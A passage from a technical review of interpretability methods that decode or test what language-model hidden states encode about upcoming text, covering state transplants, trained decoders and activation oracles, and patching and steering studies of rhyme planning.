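Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, recommend starting with equal source and target layers and placing the slot late in the prompt. For longer descriptions, they suggest a target layer earlier than the source layer. Later tokens can then attend to the transplanted state in more layers, but the state is at a layer where it would never normally occur. With a learned prompt, training also shapes the states that the tenth vector leaves in the lower layers, so they may help rather than interfere.

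### Mismatched layers and scales

Hidden states at different layers differ in length and direction, so inserting one at the wrong layer can disrupt the model's computation. Barez and colleagues list this among the method's main limitations, since the model may distort or lose information when its activations leave their usual range.

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the vectors inserted from one model into another had an average length of about 0.85, while the receiving model's own states had a length of about 68.70. Rescaling the inserted vectors to the right length left performance far below that of the undisturbed model, so length was only a small part of the problem. A transplant between equal layers of the same model is a much milder change, but the result is a reason not to assume that a rescaled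 vector will behave like a normal one.

The strength of the transplanted vector can matter within one model too. Jacobi and Niv (2025) found in *Superscopes* that transplanting hidden states sometimes fails, and transplanting the output of a single feed-forward step almost always fails. At the token "Wales", one such output produced "Tesla, Car Company". After they multiplied the vector by a constant, it produced a royal title for a woman, which fitted the prompt. Too large a constant distorts the vector. A researcher who tries many constants and keeps the most sensible phrase may find one even when the vector contains little information.

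Another remedy is to adjust the vector to its new surroundings. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) does this without training by matching the state's centre and spread to those of the target layer, using statistics from unrelated text. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, learn the adjustment instead:

f(h) = α · h + b

For Llama 3.1 8B, the trained parameters are one number α and a vector b of 4,096 numbers, while the language model stays frozen. In the test, vectors for Wikipedia topics were taken from layer 19 and inserted at the embedding layer, and the model's descriptions were compared with the true topics. The right topic ranked first for 79 per cent of the test topics, compared with 1 per cent without training.

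In a related test on another kind of vector, b alone accounted for about 85 per cent of the improvement in loss. Since b is the same for every input, it contains no information about the particular state. It works much like a soft prompt, preparing the model to describe what it receives. The topic test shows that the descriptions still depended on the state, since a constant vector could not have produced the right topic each time.

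### Text that comes from the prompt or the model

A fluent continuation can also come from associations unrelated to the transplanted state. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took the state at "broccoli" from a sentence about purple broccoli, transplanted it at x in another prompt, and asked whether x was green or purple. The models tended to answer "green". Across objects with a strongly preferred colour, four models gave the colour from the original sentence in only 23 to 48 per cent of cases, even with just two options.

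Gong and colleagues correct for this by running the same question with the plain word "broccoli" in place of the transplant:

corrected scores = (1 + α) · scores with transplant − α · scores with plain word

This subtraction raised the figures to between 49 and 73 per cent. Every right answer in the test was the less common colour, so part of the gain could come from penalising the more common colour regardless of the hidden state. Transplanting the state for a green broccoli as well would show how much of the gain came from that penalty. The same subtraction could help with "New Jersey", where the baseline would be the generic prompt followed by "New", without a transplant.

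The receiving model can also supply facts that the state lacks. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on facts about invented people, then gave it states from a copy that had never learned those facts. The trained copy named the right country, food or game in 24 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the attribute. An earlier test passed states from a model that had learned such facts to one that hadn't, and accuracy was zero for all six attributes.

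The contrast between the trained and untrained copies somewhat exaggerates the effect. Each attribute had few possible answers and the test accepted a correct answer at any target layer, so the trained copy would sometimes be right by chance, while the untrained copy would not be expected to produce invented names at all. The results still fit a simple account in which the state carries the person's name and the receiving model recalls the rest.

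In an ordinary transplant, the source and the receiver are the same model, so they have the same knowledge. If h(6, l) contains only "Madison Square Garden" and the fact that a location comes next, the layers above l can use that knowledge to compute "New York". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the transplant may add information. A successful transplant shows that the answer can be computed from the state, but the model may not have computed it by layer l.

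### Enough to steer a run

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, show how easy it is to read too much into a high transplant score. They had two 7–8B models solve school mathematics problems step by step, then transplanted single states from those solutions into runs that had to answer the same question directly. Without a transplant, Llama 3.1 8B directly answered 8.7 per cent of the problems correctly, while at least one transplant produced the right answer for 99.5 per cent of the problems.

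That figure allows many attempts, about 1,600 for a solution of 100 tokens with transplants at every second layer. In any one layer, only 18 to 33 per cent of transplants succeeded on average. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful transplants with random vectors of the same length, 20.7 per cent still led to the right answer. Some successes evidently needed only some disturbance to the model's state, since the question was still in the prompt and the model could solve it from scratch. The model was right 62.5 per cent of the time when a transplant made it write out a full solution, compared with 10.8 per cent when it gave only a final answer. Many of the states probably prompted the model to reason but did not contain the result.

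Future Lens uses prompts that do not contain the original question, so a random vector is much less likely to produce "York" there. A high score on well-chosen texts is good evidence that the state, together with the supplied tokens and the layers above it, is enough to steer the same model on another prompt. A low score may mean only that the prompt, layer or scale was unsuitable.

Researchers often call the method causal because they intervene on a state and watch the output change. But the change happens in the foreign run, where the transplanted state is the only source of information about the landmark. In the original run, the model can attend from "New" directly to "Madison Square Garden" and predict "York" without using the state at "in". Testing whether it does requires activation patching in the original run.

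## Train a decoder to write out the continuation

A hidden state can encode what the next paragraph will be about without determining which word comes at any given position. Suppose the state at a paragraph break makes it certain that "migraine" will occur once between k = 2 and k = 11, with each of the ten positions equally likely. The best possible readout for each of these offsets then gives "migraine" a probability of 10 per cent. If "the" has a probability of 12 per cent at each offset, it will be the top guess of all ten readouts. A perfect probe that writes text would include "migraine" in every sample, so anyone reading the samples could see what the state encodes.

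A generative probe follows the chain rule, predicting each token from the ones it has already generated, so it avoids mismatches like "San York". During training, researchers normally supply the true earlier tokens, so the training target is conditional on them. During testing, the probe usually receives none of the true tokens, so the task is marginal for the whole passage.

However, a decoder produces fluent text even when the activation contains nothing relevant, filling the gaps with stock phrases and plausible facts from its own training. A good continuation therefore shows what the activation and a capable decoder can produce together, and much of it can come from the decoder.

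### Two probes for the next paragraph

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) uses two generative probes to recover the next paragraph that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes from the model's activations at the double line break just before it. A larger model turned web pages into writing prompts, each with a title and a few topics to cover. The 3B model then answered a million of these prompts at temperature 0.3, which favours the most probable tokens. Splitting the answers at double line breaks gave about 10 million paragraphs. *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) had shown that transplanting the activations of the double-line-break token alone carries over significant information about the following paragraph.

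The first probe, Continuation ParaScope, needs no training. The researchers start with a prompt that contains only the model's start marker and a double line break. They replace the line break's states in every layer with those from the original text, whereas Pal and colleagues replaced the state in only one layer. The model then writes up to 128 tokens. These tokens attend to the original keys and values at the line break in all layers, so the placeholder's own states don't affect them. The result is nearly the same as letting the model continue its original text after deleting everything from the cache except the start marker and the line break. Because the last layer's state is also replaced, the model reproduces its ordinary prediction at k = 1, which accounts for some of the resemblance to the true paragraph.

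The second probe uses SONAR, an existing text autoencoder. SONAR's encoder turns a passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder turns such a vector back into text. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map from the 3B model's activations, r, to the SONAR vector of the paragraph to come:

ẑ = A · r + c

text = SONAR decoder(ẑ)

They call this the TAE ParaScope, where TAE stands for "text autoencoder". The input r contains what the attention and feed-forward parts of the last 12 of 28 layers add to the residual stream at the line break, with each number rescaled to a standard range. These are 24 vectors of 3,072 numbers each, or 73,728 numbers in total, so the linear map A has about 75 million weights. The researchers fitted these weights on 100,000 paragraphs. A small neural network in place of the linear map did no better.

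### What five revealed tokens are worth

Accuracy at each offset would be a poor score here, because a close paraphrase may match the original in hardly any position. Pochinkov and colleagues instead used a separate embedding model, which turns each paragraph into a vector, and took the cosine similarity between the probe's text and the true paragraph. Such a number means little without reference points, so they added several:

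- When the model wrote from the blank prompt with no transplant, similarity was 0.20.
- When it received the whole original context and wrote the paragraph again, similarity was 0.82. It was below 1 because sampling produces a different paragraph each time.
- When SONAR encoded and decoded the true paragraph, similarity was 0.94, so the autoencoder itself loses little.

To get reference scores between these points, Pochinkov and colleagues gave the model the blank prompt plus the first one, five or ten tokens of the true paragraph and let it continue. Revealing five tokens gave a similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the untrained transplant and 0.55 for the SONAR map. They conclude that the activations contain about five tokens' worth of information about the future text.

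This doesn't mean that the line break encodes the next five tokens. How much five tokens reveal depends on the paragraph. One of the published samples opens with "In conclusion, the concept of", and the transplant reproduced those words but then discussed nothingness, while the original discussed meritocracy. Another opens with "Understanding your migraine triggers", which reveals the subject. Similarity also hardly improves after 20 revealed tokens. Embedding models tend to give extra weight to the start of a text. If the revealed tokens were included in the text being compared, as seems likely, this favoured the baseline, and the two probes may match slightly more revealed tokens than the scale suggests.

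The researchers also used BLEURT, a network that rates how well a text matches the meaning of a reference, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the paragraphs against a rubric. A subject grade of 2 out of 4 means the paragraph and the reference are in related fields, such as history and archaeology. A details grade of 2 out of 3 means they share details, with some supporting facts.

| Score | Untrained transplant | SONAR map | With revealed tokens | Full context |
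|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 (five) | 0.82 |
| BLEURT | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 (five) | 0.62 |
| Subject graded 2 or higher | 43% | 76% | 51% (ten) | 99% |
| Details graded 2 or higher | 15% | 3% | 17% (five) | 79% |

The SONAR map was ahead on the first three scores and far behind on the last. At the looser threshold for details, which requires only basic overlap, the two probes were close, at 52 and 57 per cent. The SONAR map was therefore more informative than ten revealed tokens about the subject, but less informative than five about the finer details.

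In two samples, the SONAR map kept the topic of the true paragraph and the transplant did not. One true paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The SONAR map produced text about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, while the transplant produced a template that left the year, place and field blank and didn't mention poetry. For a paragraph about migraine triggers, the SONAR map also wrote about migraines, while the transplant gave advice about sleep.

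This is likely because of how the map was fitted. Linear regression normally minimises squared distance, so the best prediction is the average of the SONAR vectors of all the paragraphs that could follow. The average keeps what those paragraphs share, which is mostly the subject, and loses the city and the year. SONAR's decoder still has to output some city, so "Cologne" probably came from the decoder. The transplant samples one continuation, which can get the details right or miss the subject altogether.

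The embedding score also suits the SONAR map, because the map learned to predict text embeddings and the score compares text embeddings, though of a different kind. With a second embedding model, the SONAR map scored 0.51, five revealed tokens 0.44 and the transplant 0.33. The order is the same as with the first model, but the transplant looks much weaker.

The two probes often succeed on different paragraphs. Kendall's τ between their scores was 0.43, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. It was 0.82 between the linear map and the small neural network. So when one probe fails on a paragraph, the other may still recover something from the same activations. The blank-prompt baseline also makes both probes' task look harder than it is, because the activations encode the earlier text, and a reader could often guess the next subject from that text.

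### Where and when the next topic appears

Pochinkov and colleagues used the untrained transplant to find which layers most affect the topic of the continuation. They prompted the model for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then a second paragraph, about polycystic kidney disease in one run and monster trucks in the other. They took the line-break states from both runs, combined the lower layers of one with the upper layers of the other, and measured which second topic the resulting text resembled. In a model with 42 layers, the states from layers 25 to 35 had the largest effect, shifting similarity by 0.15 to 0.25. Earlier layers shifted it by less than 0.05. The last layer added about 0.1, which the researchers attribute to its direct control over the first token.

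They then varied the position of the transplant in Gemma 2 9B, from ten tokens before the line break to ten tokens after it. Over 20 pairs of topics, average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They take this as moderate evidence that the model plans a paragraph only when it processes the break.

The method would give a similar result even if the plan existed earlier. A state from the middle of a paragraph leads the model to continue that paragraph, so the text resembles the first topic whether or not the state also encodes the second. A follow-up experiment placed a line break at other positions. With the break five tokens before the true end of the paragraph, similarity to the second topic was already 0.45. The model can therefore switch topics early if a line break is inserted, but it may work out the new topic from the prompt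 at that break. A classifier trained to identify the second topic from states inside the first paragraph would be a more direct test.

Results for whole answers were weaker. Another model summarised each answer as a short outline, and a linear map predicted the outline's SONAR vector from the activations at the line break after the prompt. The decoded text matched the outline's subject at least moderately in 54 per cent of cases, though the prompt had already named the topics. Only 24 per cent shared even minimal details with the outline. For an outline about student loans, the decoder repeated "Increased Expenditure" more than a dozen times. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that a 3B model either doesn't plan at this scale or doesn't encode the plan linearly. Repetition like this could also mean that the predicted vector was unlike the vectors the SONAR decoder normally receives.

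### A decoder behind a sparse bottleneck

Neither ParaScope shows which part of the activation produced a given phrase. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by forcing the activation through a short list of concepts before it reaches the decoder. For an activation a, taken from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the encoder computes

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

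W_enc has 32,768 rows, one for each concept, so it turns the vector a, which has 4,096 numbers, into 32,768 concept strengths. TopK keeps the 16 largest strengths and sets the others to zero, and W_emb turns the result into a′, a vector of the same size as a. The decoder, a copy of the 8B model with a low-rank adapter, receives a′ in place of a token embedding. A researcher can trace the decoder's output back to the active concepts and inspect what text usually activates each one.

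Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on web text, in passages of 48 tokens. The frozen model processes the first 32. The encoder compresses the activations at tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the last 16 tokens, s₁ to s₁₆:

loss = −Σ log q(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, encoded activations), summed over i = 1 to 16

The decoder receives information about the first 16 tokens only through the activations of the next 16. It predicts each target after s₁ from both the activations and the true tokens before that target. At s₁₀ it already has nine true tokens, which will be enough to predict many words. The loss therefore mixes predictions that depend heavily on the activations with others that may barely depend on them.

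The loss fell steadily across training runs of 18 to 144 million tokens. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the encoder learns to pass on more useful information. However, the decoder was also learning to predict short stretches of web text, which would lower the loss even if the encoder didn't change. On questions about the user, removing the bottleneck at test time improved the answers after 18 million tokens of training but made them worse after 36 or 72 million. This is some further evidence that the encoder improved, though the same pattern would appear if the decoder had adapted to the encoder's output.

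The concepts' interpretability scores began to level off after about 100 million tokens, even as prediction improved. Without a correction, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing among the top 16 in the run of 72 million tokens. Adding a loss term that pushes inactive concepts towards current activations kept over 90 per cent of the concepts in use.

Huang and colleagues expected the decoder to do better when trained on the 8B model's own probabilities than on the actual web text. The results were similar but slightly worse, and interpretability levelled off earlier. They measured success by how clear the concepts were, so this result doesn't undermine the case for using the model's probabilities when the aim is to measure what its states encode about its own predictions.

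The bottleneck could in principle carry 11 tokens of text at each position. Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 can convey about 196 bits, even without counting their strengths, and a token from Llama's vocabulary takes at most 17 bits. The bottleneck makes the content easier to inspect, but the decoder could still recover the earlier text and continue it.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a decoder that takes activations together with a question in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models under study, in most cases with a low-rank adapter. The prompt gives the number of the source layer, a row of question marks as placeholders, one for each activation, and then the question. To test for future text, the question asks for the next J tokens. In an early layer, the method adds the activation v to the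 placeholder's own state h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula gives every inserted vector the same length as the state it joins, so activations from any layer have a suitable scale. This discards any information in the original length of v. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the state, but its length then grew by a factor of up to 100,000 during training.

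In 600,000 of roughly a million training examples, the decoder predicts text near the activations, with half the examples using later tokens as the target and half using earlier ones. Half use a single activation and half use a run of neighbouring positions. If the two choices are independent, about 150,000 examples match the Future Lens task of predicting the following text from one hidden state. The activations come from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, and the text is an equal mix of web pages and chats. The remaining examples are yes-or-no classifications and questions about a model's instructions.

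The examples about earlier tokens train the oracle to recover the text that led to an activation. If it can do this, it can also answer questions about later tokens by continuing the recovered text, as any language model would. A correct continuation is therefore weak evidence that the activation itself contained a forecast.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the context task helps by comparing two training sets of 400,000 examples, one with 60 per cent context-task examples and one with none. Training with the task gave better results on most tests. Those tests covered things like secret words and facts about invented people, so the results show that learning to predict nearby tokens helps the oracle interpret activations, but they don't measure how well it predicts future text.

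Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that web pages are the wrong training material for this task. A human chose the next words, so the oracle can predict them from the preceding text without learning much about the model's own forecast. When they replaced the web text with reasoning written by the studied model, the average score on their benchmark of eleven tests rose from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance. They call the effect modest. Few of the tests concern upcoming text, so the gain in predicting the model's own continuation could be larger or smaller.

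Replacing the original questions about a model's instructions helped more, raising the score from 0.244 to 0.310. To make the new questions, another language model split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from only the first part, and it had to get the content of the second part right but not the exact tokens. Bauer and colleagues also considered the original questions low quality, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from asking about later text.

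The best single layer was 62 per cent of the way through the model, and five neighbouring layers from about that depth did better. That depth is close to the range that mattered most for the next paragraph in the ParaScope experiments, although the two studies tested different abilities.

Bauer and colleagues warn that although the loss on past and future tokens falls very reliably with more data, the oracle may only be learning surface statistics that don't help on any other test. The same caution applies to the falling loss of Predictive Concept Decoders. More recent training mixes include other future targets. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a mix in which 37.5 per cent of the data is context prediction on web text, 20 per cent is predicting a response and 5 per cent is predicting the next step in a chain of reasoning. This oracle also receives activations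 from every layer, each inserted at the corresponding layer of the decoder.

### Future content without a future target

A decoder can also produce future content when its main training never asks for it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The first writes a description z of an activation h, and the second turns the description back into an activation, R(z). Training minimises the distance between the two:

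loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Mentioning a future word helps only if it makes the reconstruction more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Unlike a linear readout, the descriptions could reveal this word without being given the right offset.

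Before the main training, however, the researchers fitted the decoder to summaries in which another Claude model had listed the features most useful for predicting what comes next in a text. This gave the decoder some bias toward describing upcoming text. It could also guess "rabbit" from "carrot" and "grab it" alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may infer things that the activation doesn't encode.

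The decoder's descriptions also contain false statements, including quotations of earlier text that doesn't exist. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, much as the SONAR map got the poetry conference right but its city wrong. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring positions, so the researchers trusted repeated claims more. Repetition is weaker evidence for a guess like "rabbit", because if several neighbouring states encode the carrot and the rhyme, the decoder could make the same guess from each of them.

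## Test whether the model uses the information

A decoder may produce "rabbit" from the state at a line break even if the model never uses that state, since later tokens can attend directly to the words of the first line. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the state during the original task, rather than in an unrelated prompt as in a transplant, and check whether the output changes.

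### Patching, steering and ablation

Researchers change states in three main ways. In the table, h(t, l) is the state in an ordinary run (the clean run), and h′(t, l) is the state at the same place in a run on a contrasting prompt (the corrupt run).

| Method | Change at position t, layer l | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | replace h(t, l) with h′(t, l) | share of outputs that switch to the corrupt run's answer |
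| Steering | add m · v to h(t, l) | share of outputs that switch to the answer v stands for |
| Ablation | remove part of h(t, l), or set it to zero | drop in accuracy or in the probability of the original answer |

The steering vector v is usually the difference between two average states. For a rhyme, it is the average over many lines that end in one sound minus the average over lines that end in another. The multiplier m sets the strength of the steering.

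Patching and steering test whether a change at one place is enough to redirect the output, while ablation tests whether the output depends on what was there. The results can differ if a model keeps the same information at two positions. Ablating one copy may leave the output unchanged even though the model normally uses both. Patching one copy makes the two copies conflict, and the output depends on which has more influence. A patch score of 63 per cent means that the output followed the inserted state in 63 per cent of the samples, not that this position normally supplies 63 per cent of the information.

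### One couplet, clean and patched

*Where's the Plan?* lists pairs of prompts that differ in one word. One clean prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright,". The corrupt prompt has "fear" in place of "fright". Both then continue with the same opening of the second line, "and hoped that". The patch takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupt prompt and save the state at "fear" after layer 1.
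2. Run the model on the clean prompt and, after layer 1, replace the state at "fright" with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers and all later tokens run as usual.
4. Sample 20 continuations and count those whose last word rhymes with "fear".

A clean run might end "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The patched run ended "and hoped that someone would appear", although its prompt did not contain the word "fear".

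The researchers also inserted a vector of zeros, or a state from a sentence about sunny weather, to test whether just any disturbance would have the same effect. Both controls left the rate of the new rhyme near zero, whereas the state from "fear" raised it to a peak of 90 per cent in Qwen3-32B and 96 per cent in Gemma-3-27B.

However, this result provides little evidence about planning. After a single layer, the state at "fright" still mainly represents the word itself, so the patch is almost the same as editing the prompt. A patch at the line break is more informative because a line break has no sound, so any information about the rhyme must have reached it through attention.

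### Readable in three families, used in one model

*Where's the Plan?* compared probes that predicted the last word of the couplet from the state at the line break with probes that predicted it from the state at the first word of the second line. If a model prepares the rhyme at the line break, the line-break probes should do clearly better. The difference in accuracy, measured at the layer where it was largest, grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the intervals for models of up to 8 billion weights included zero, but the largest model in each family had a clear difference.

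Patching gave a different picture. The researchers patched either the last word of the first line or the line break, one layer at a time, in 14 models. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples, with a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78. The peak came at layer 33 of 62. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was close to zero in every layer. It stayed close to zero even when the researchers replaced the states in all layers at once:

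| Model | Last word patched, all layers | Line break patched, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The paper calls this a handoff. Patching the line break in an early layer has no effect because higher layers still copy the sound of "fright" into that position. After that, later tokens get the rhyme from the line break, so patching the last word no longer changes the rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, later tokens kept getting the rhyme from the last word.

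These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each. Samples from the same pair are not independent, and at layer 33 the rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. The researchers were right to resample whole pairs when computing the interval, but with only five pairs this method tends to give intervals that are too narrow. A standard small-sample correction would widen the interval to about 39 to 87 per cent. The true rate could be well above or below 63 per cent, but it is very unlikely to be near zero.

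A steering experiment on more data supports the contrast between the models. The researchers computed vectors for ten rhyme sounds, using 100 lines for each, and tested them on new lines. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break between layers 30 and 40 produced the intended rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of cases. In the other two models, steering at the line break again had almost no effect, while steering at the last word worked.

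### Five attention heads

A head is one of the parallel attention computations in a layer. The researchers looked for the heads that carry rhyme information to the line break in Gemma-3-27B by ranking heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the line break attended to the last word. Three heads gave that word 95 to 99 per cent of their attention.

They then replaced the heads' outputs at the line break with outputs from the corrupt run. Replacing the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect. Replacing the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, redirected the rhyme in 46 per cent of samples, about three quarters of the effect of replacing the whole state. The three heads that attended almost exclusively to the last word were not enough, so attention weights alone would have been a poor guide to which heads matter.

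Outputs from the corrupt run could differ for reasons other than the last word's state at that point. A stricter test called path patching rules this out. The researchers first ran the clean prompt with only the last word's state replaced and recorded what each head then sent to the line break. In a second clean run, they inserted only those recorded outputs. Patching the five heads this way redirected the rhyme in 57 per cent of samples, or 90 per cent of the full effect. Patching randomly chosen heads or feed-forward outputs had no effect.

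The 90 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several set sizes on the same five pairs and five heads gave the best result. Ten heads gave 47 per cent and fifteen gave 32. The paper also notes that the interval around the recovered share extends beyond 100 per cent.

### Other studies of rhyme

An earlier study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), found a similar role for the line break in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. Haiku completed the couplet about the carrot with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model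 wrote a line leading to "habit" and dropped the comparison with "like". The same kind of intervention had no effect at any other position.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", ending in the injected word instead of a rhyme for "light". They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their features may have missed some planned words, or the model may not always plan. The features come from an approximation of Haiku, although the interventions changed the original model.

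Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They built vectors for ten rhyme families from 85 lines each, multiplied them by 1.5 and added them at a single token. Steering at the last word consistently changed the rhyme, and the steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered models rhymed at all. For each pair of rhyme families, they used the layer and position where steering worked best, which somewhat favours the method.

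Maar and colleagues also tested whether the coming rhyme affects the middle of the line. They deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the second line leads naturally to its rhyme, the model should often find a word with the right sound even without the first line. All the models did so more often than chance, and the researchers conclude that even models with a billion weights plan.

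Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model's activations at "Texas" may help produce "Austin", but the model would probably write "is" anyway, so this would not count as planning.

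They found planning of this kind over a very short distance in Qwen3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant" next. Only the 14B model, the largest in which they traced features, chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Setting the features for the coming noun to zero reduced the probability of "an", and multiplying them by five raised it in cases the model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on cases that required "a", which the models choose by default. This agrees with Kim and Lee's finding that models use the sound of the predicted word to choose the article.

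For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened the features for a new one. The larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with up to 60 per cent for ordinary rhyming. They then removed the last word from both the steered and the original second lines and steered the model towards the new rhyme again. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either line, so the earlier words in the steered line had not made it noticeably more likely. They found that in larger models the rhyme usually enters near the end of the second line, when the model attends back to the first.

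| Study | Models | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | inject a word at the line break | 70% end in that word |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | steer at the best layer and position | new rhyme about as common as normal rhyming |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | change rhyme features after line one | about 40% new rhyme in larger models |
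| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 open models | replace the state at the line break | up to 63% in Gemma-3-27B, near zero in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models |

In all the studies, a change at the end of the first line can redirect a rhyme several words later. *Where's the Plan?* and Maar and colleagues both find that in most open models, the last word is where this change works. Gemma-3-27B and Haiku are the exceptions.

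They disagree about how far ahead the rhyme affects other words, partly because of their tests. Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards words that rhyme with "light", and it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The word "golden" makes "light" easy to guess without the first line. But the model could have started planning for the rhyme only when it chose "golden", so it could pass the fill-in test without a plan from the start of the line. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's evidence that larger models plan short phrases, such as "in the night".

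Whether a test finds planning depends on the criterion as much as on the model. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for features that promote one particular later word and that, when suppressed, change the words before it. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote that word. In some programming tasks, features in the same model did meet both conditions. In one task, the model was writing a command to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which needed the index "1". When the researchers suppressed features for "1" before the model wrote the preceding comma, it closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test.

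### The past word or the coming word

The first line already determines the sound that ends the second. A state at the line break that encodes "rhymes with fright" could be a record of the first line's last word, which the model uses later to choose a rhyme. The patch from "fear" changes that record, and the rhyme changes with it, whether or not the model has already settled on "appear". The handoff in Gemma-3-27B therefore shows that the model moves the rhyme sound to a new position and uses it there, but not that it has chosen a word.

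The probe results are ambiguous in the same way, because a probe can learn which words usually rhyme with "fright" and predict "night" from the sound alone.

The results for Haiku are better evidence of a plan. Suppressing "rabbit" left the first line unchanged but altered both the rhyme word and the words leading up to it. Because "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", a memory of how "grab it" sounds would not explain these changes.

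Patching could make a similar comparison with two first lines that both end in "fright" but call for different rhymes. For example, a line about darkness might lead to "night" and one about boxing to "fight". If a patch at the line break changed the model's rhyme from "night" to "fight", it would have carried more than a sound. But it might have carried only the topic, from which the model could work out the word later, so the researcher would also need to check whether features for "fight" were active at the line break.

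### Unnatural states and backup routes

In the patched run, the last word is still "fright", but the line break contains information about "fear". No ordinary prompt produces this combination, so the model may not behave as it normally does. *Where's the Plan?* acknowledges that the state at the line break might influence the rhyme only when a researcher inserts it.

Steering can be even less natural. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and the new ones by 7, values they found by trial and error. Lindsey and colleagues needed six times the normal activation in an experiment on synonyms. Large changes can disrupt the text in ways that resemble the removal of a plan, so Nainani and colleagues record "can't say" when steering produces nonsense. They do the same when the target word is already in the prompt, since the model may just be copying it.

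Removing a connection from an ordinary run would avoid the conflict between "fright" and "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, a researcher could block the five heads from passing information to the line break and count how many couplets still rhyme. If the rhymes disappeared, that would show the model needs this route. If they survived, later tokens might be attending to "fright" directly. Blocking the direct route as well would show whether it was a backup.

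Patching a position could also have almost no effect because the model can get the same information from another position. When the researchers patched the line break in Qwen3-32B, every later token could still attend to the original last word. The model might normally use both positions but follow the last word when they disagree. To test this, the researchers could patch the line break while blocking later tokens from attending to the last word. If the rhyme then followed the patch, it would show that the model can use the line break, even though it doesn't rely on it in ordinary runs. The published result rules out a dominant role for the line break, but it may still have a minor or redundant one.

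### A direction that reads well may steer badly

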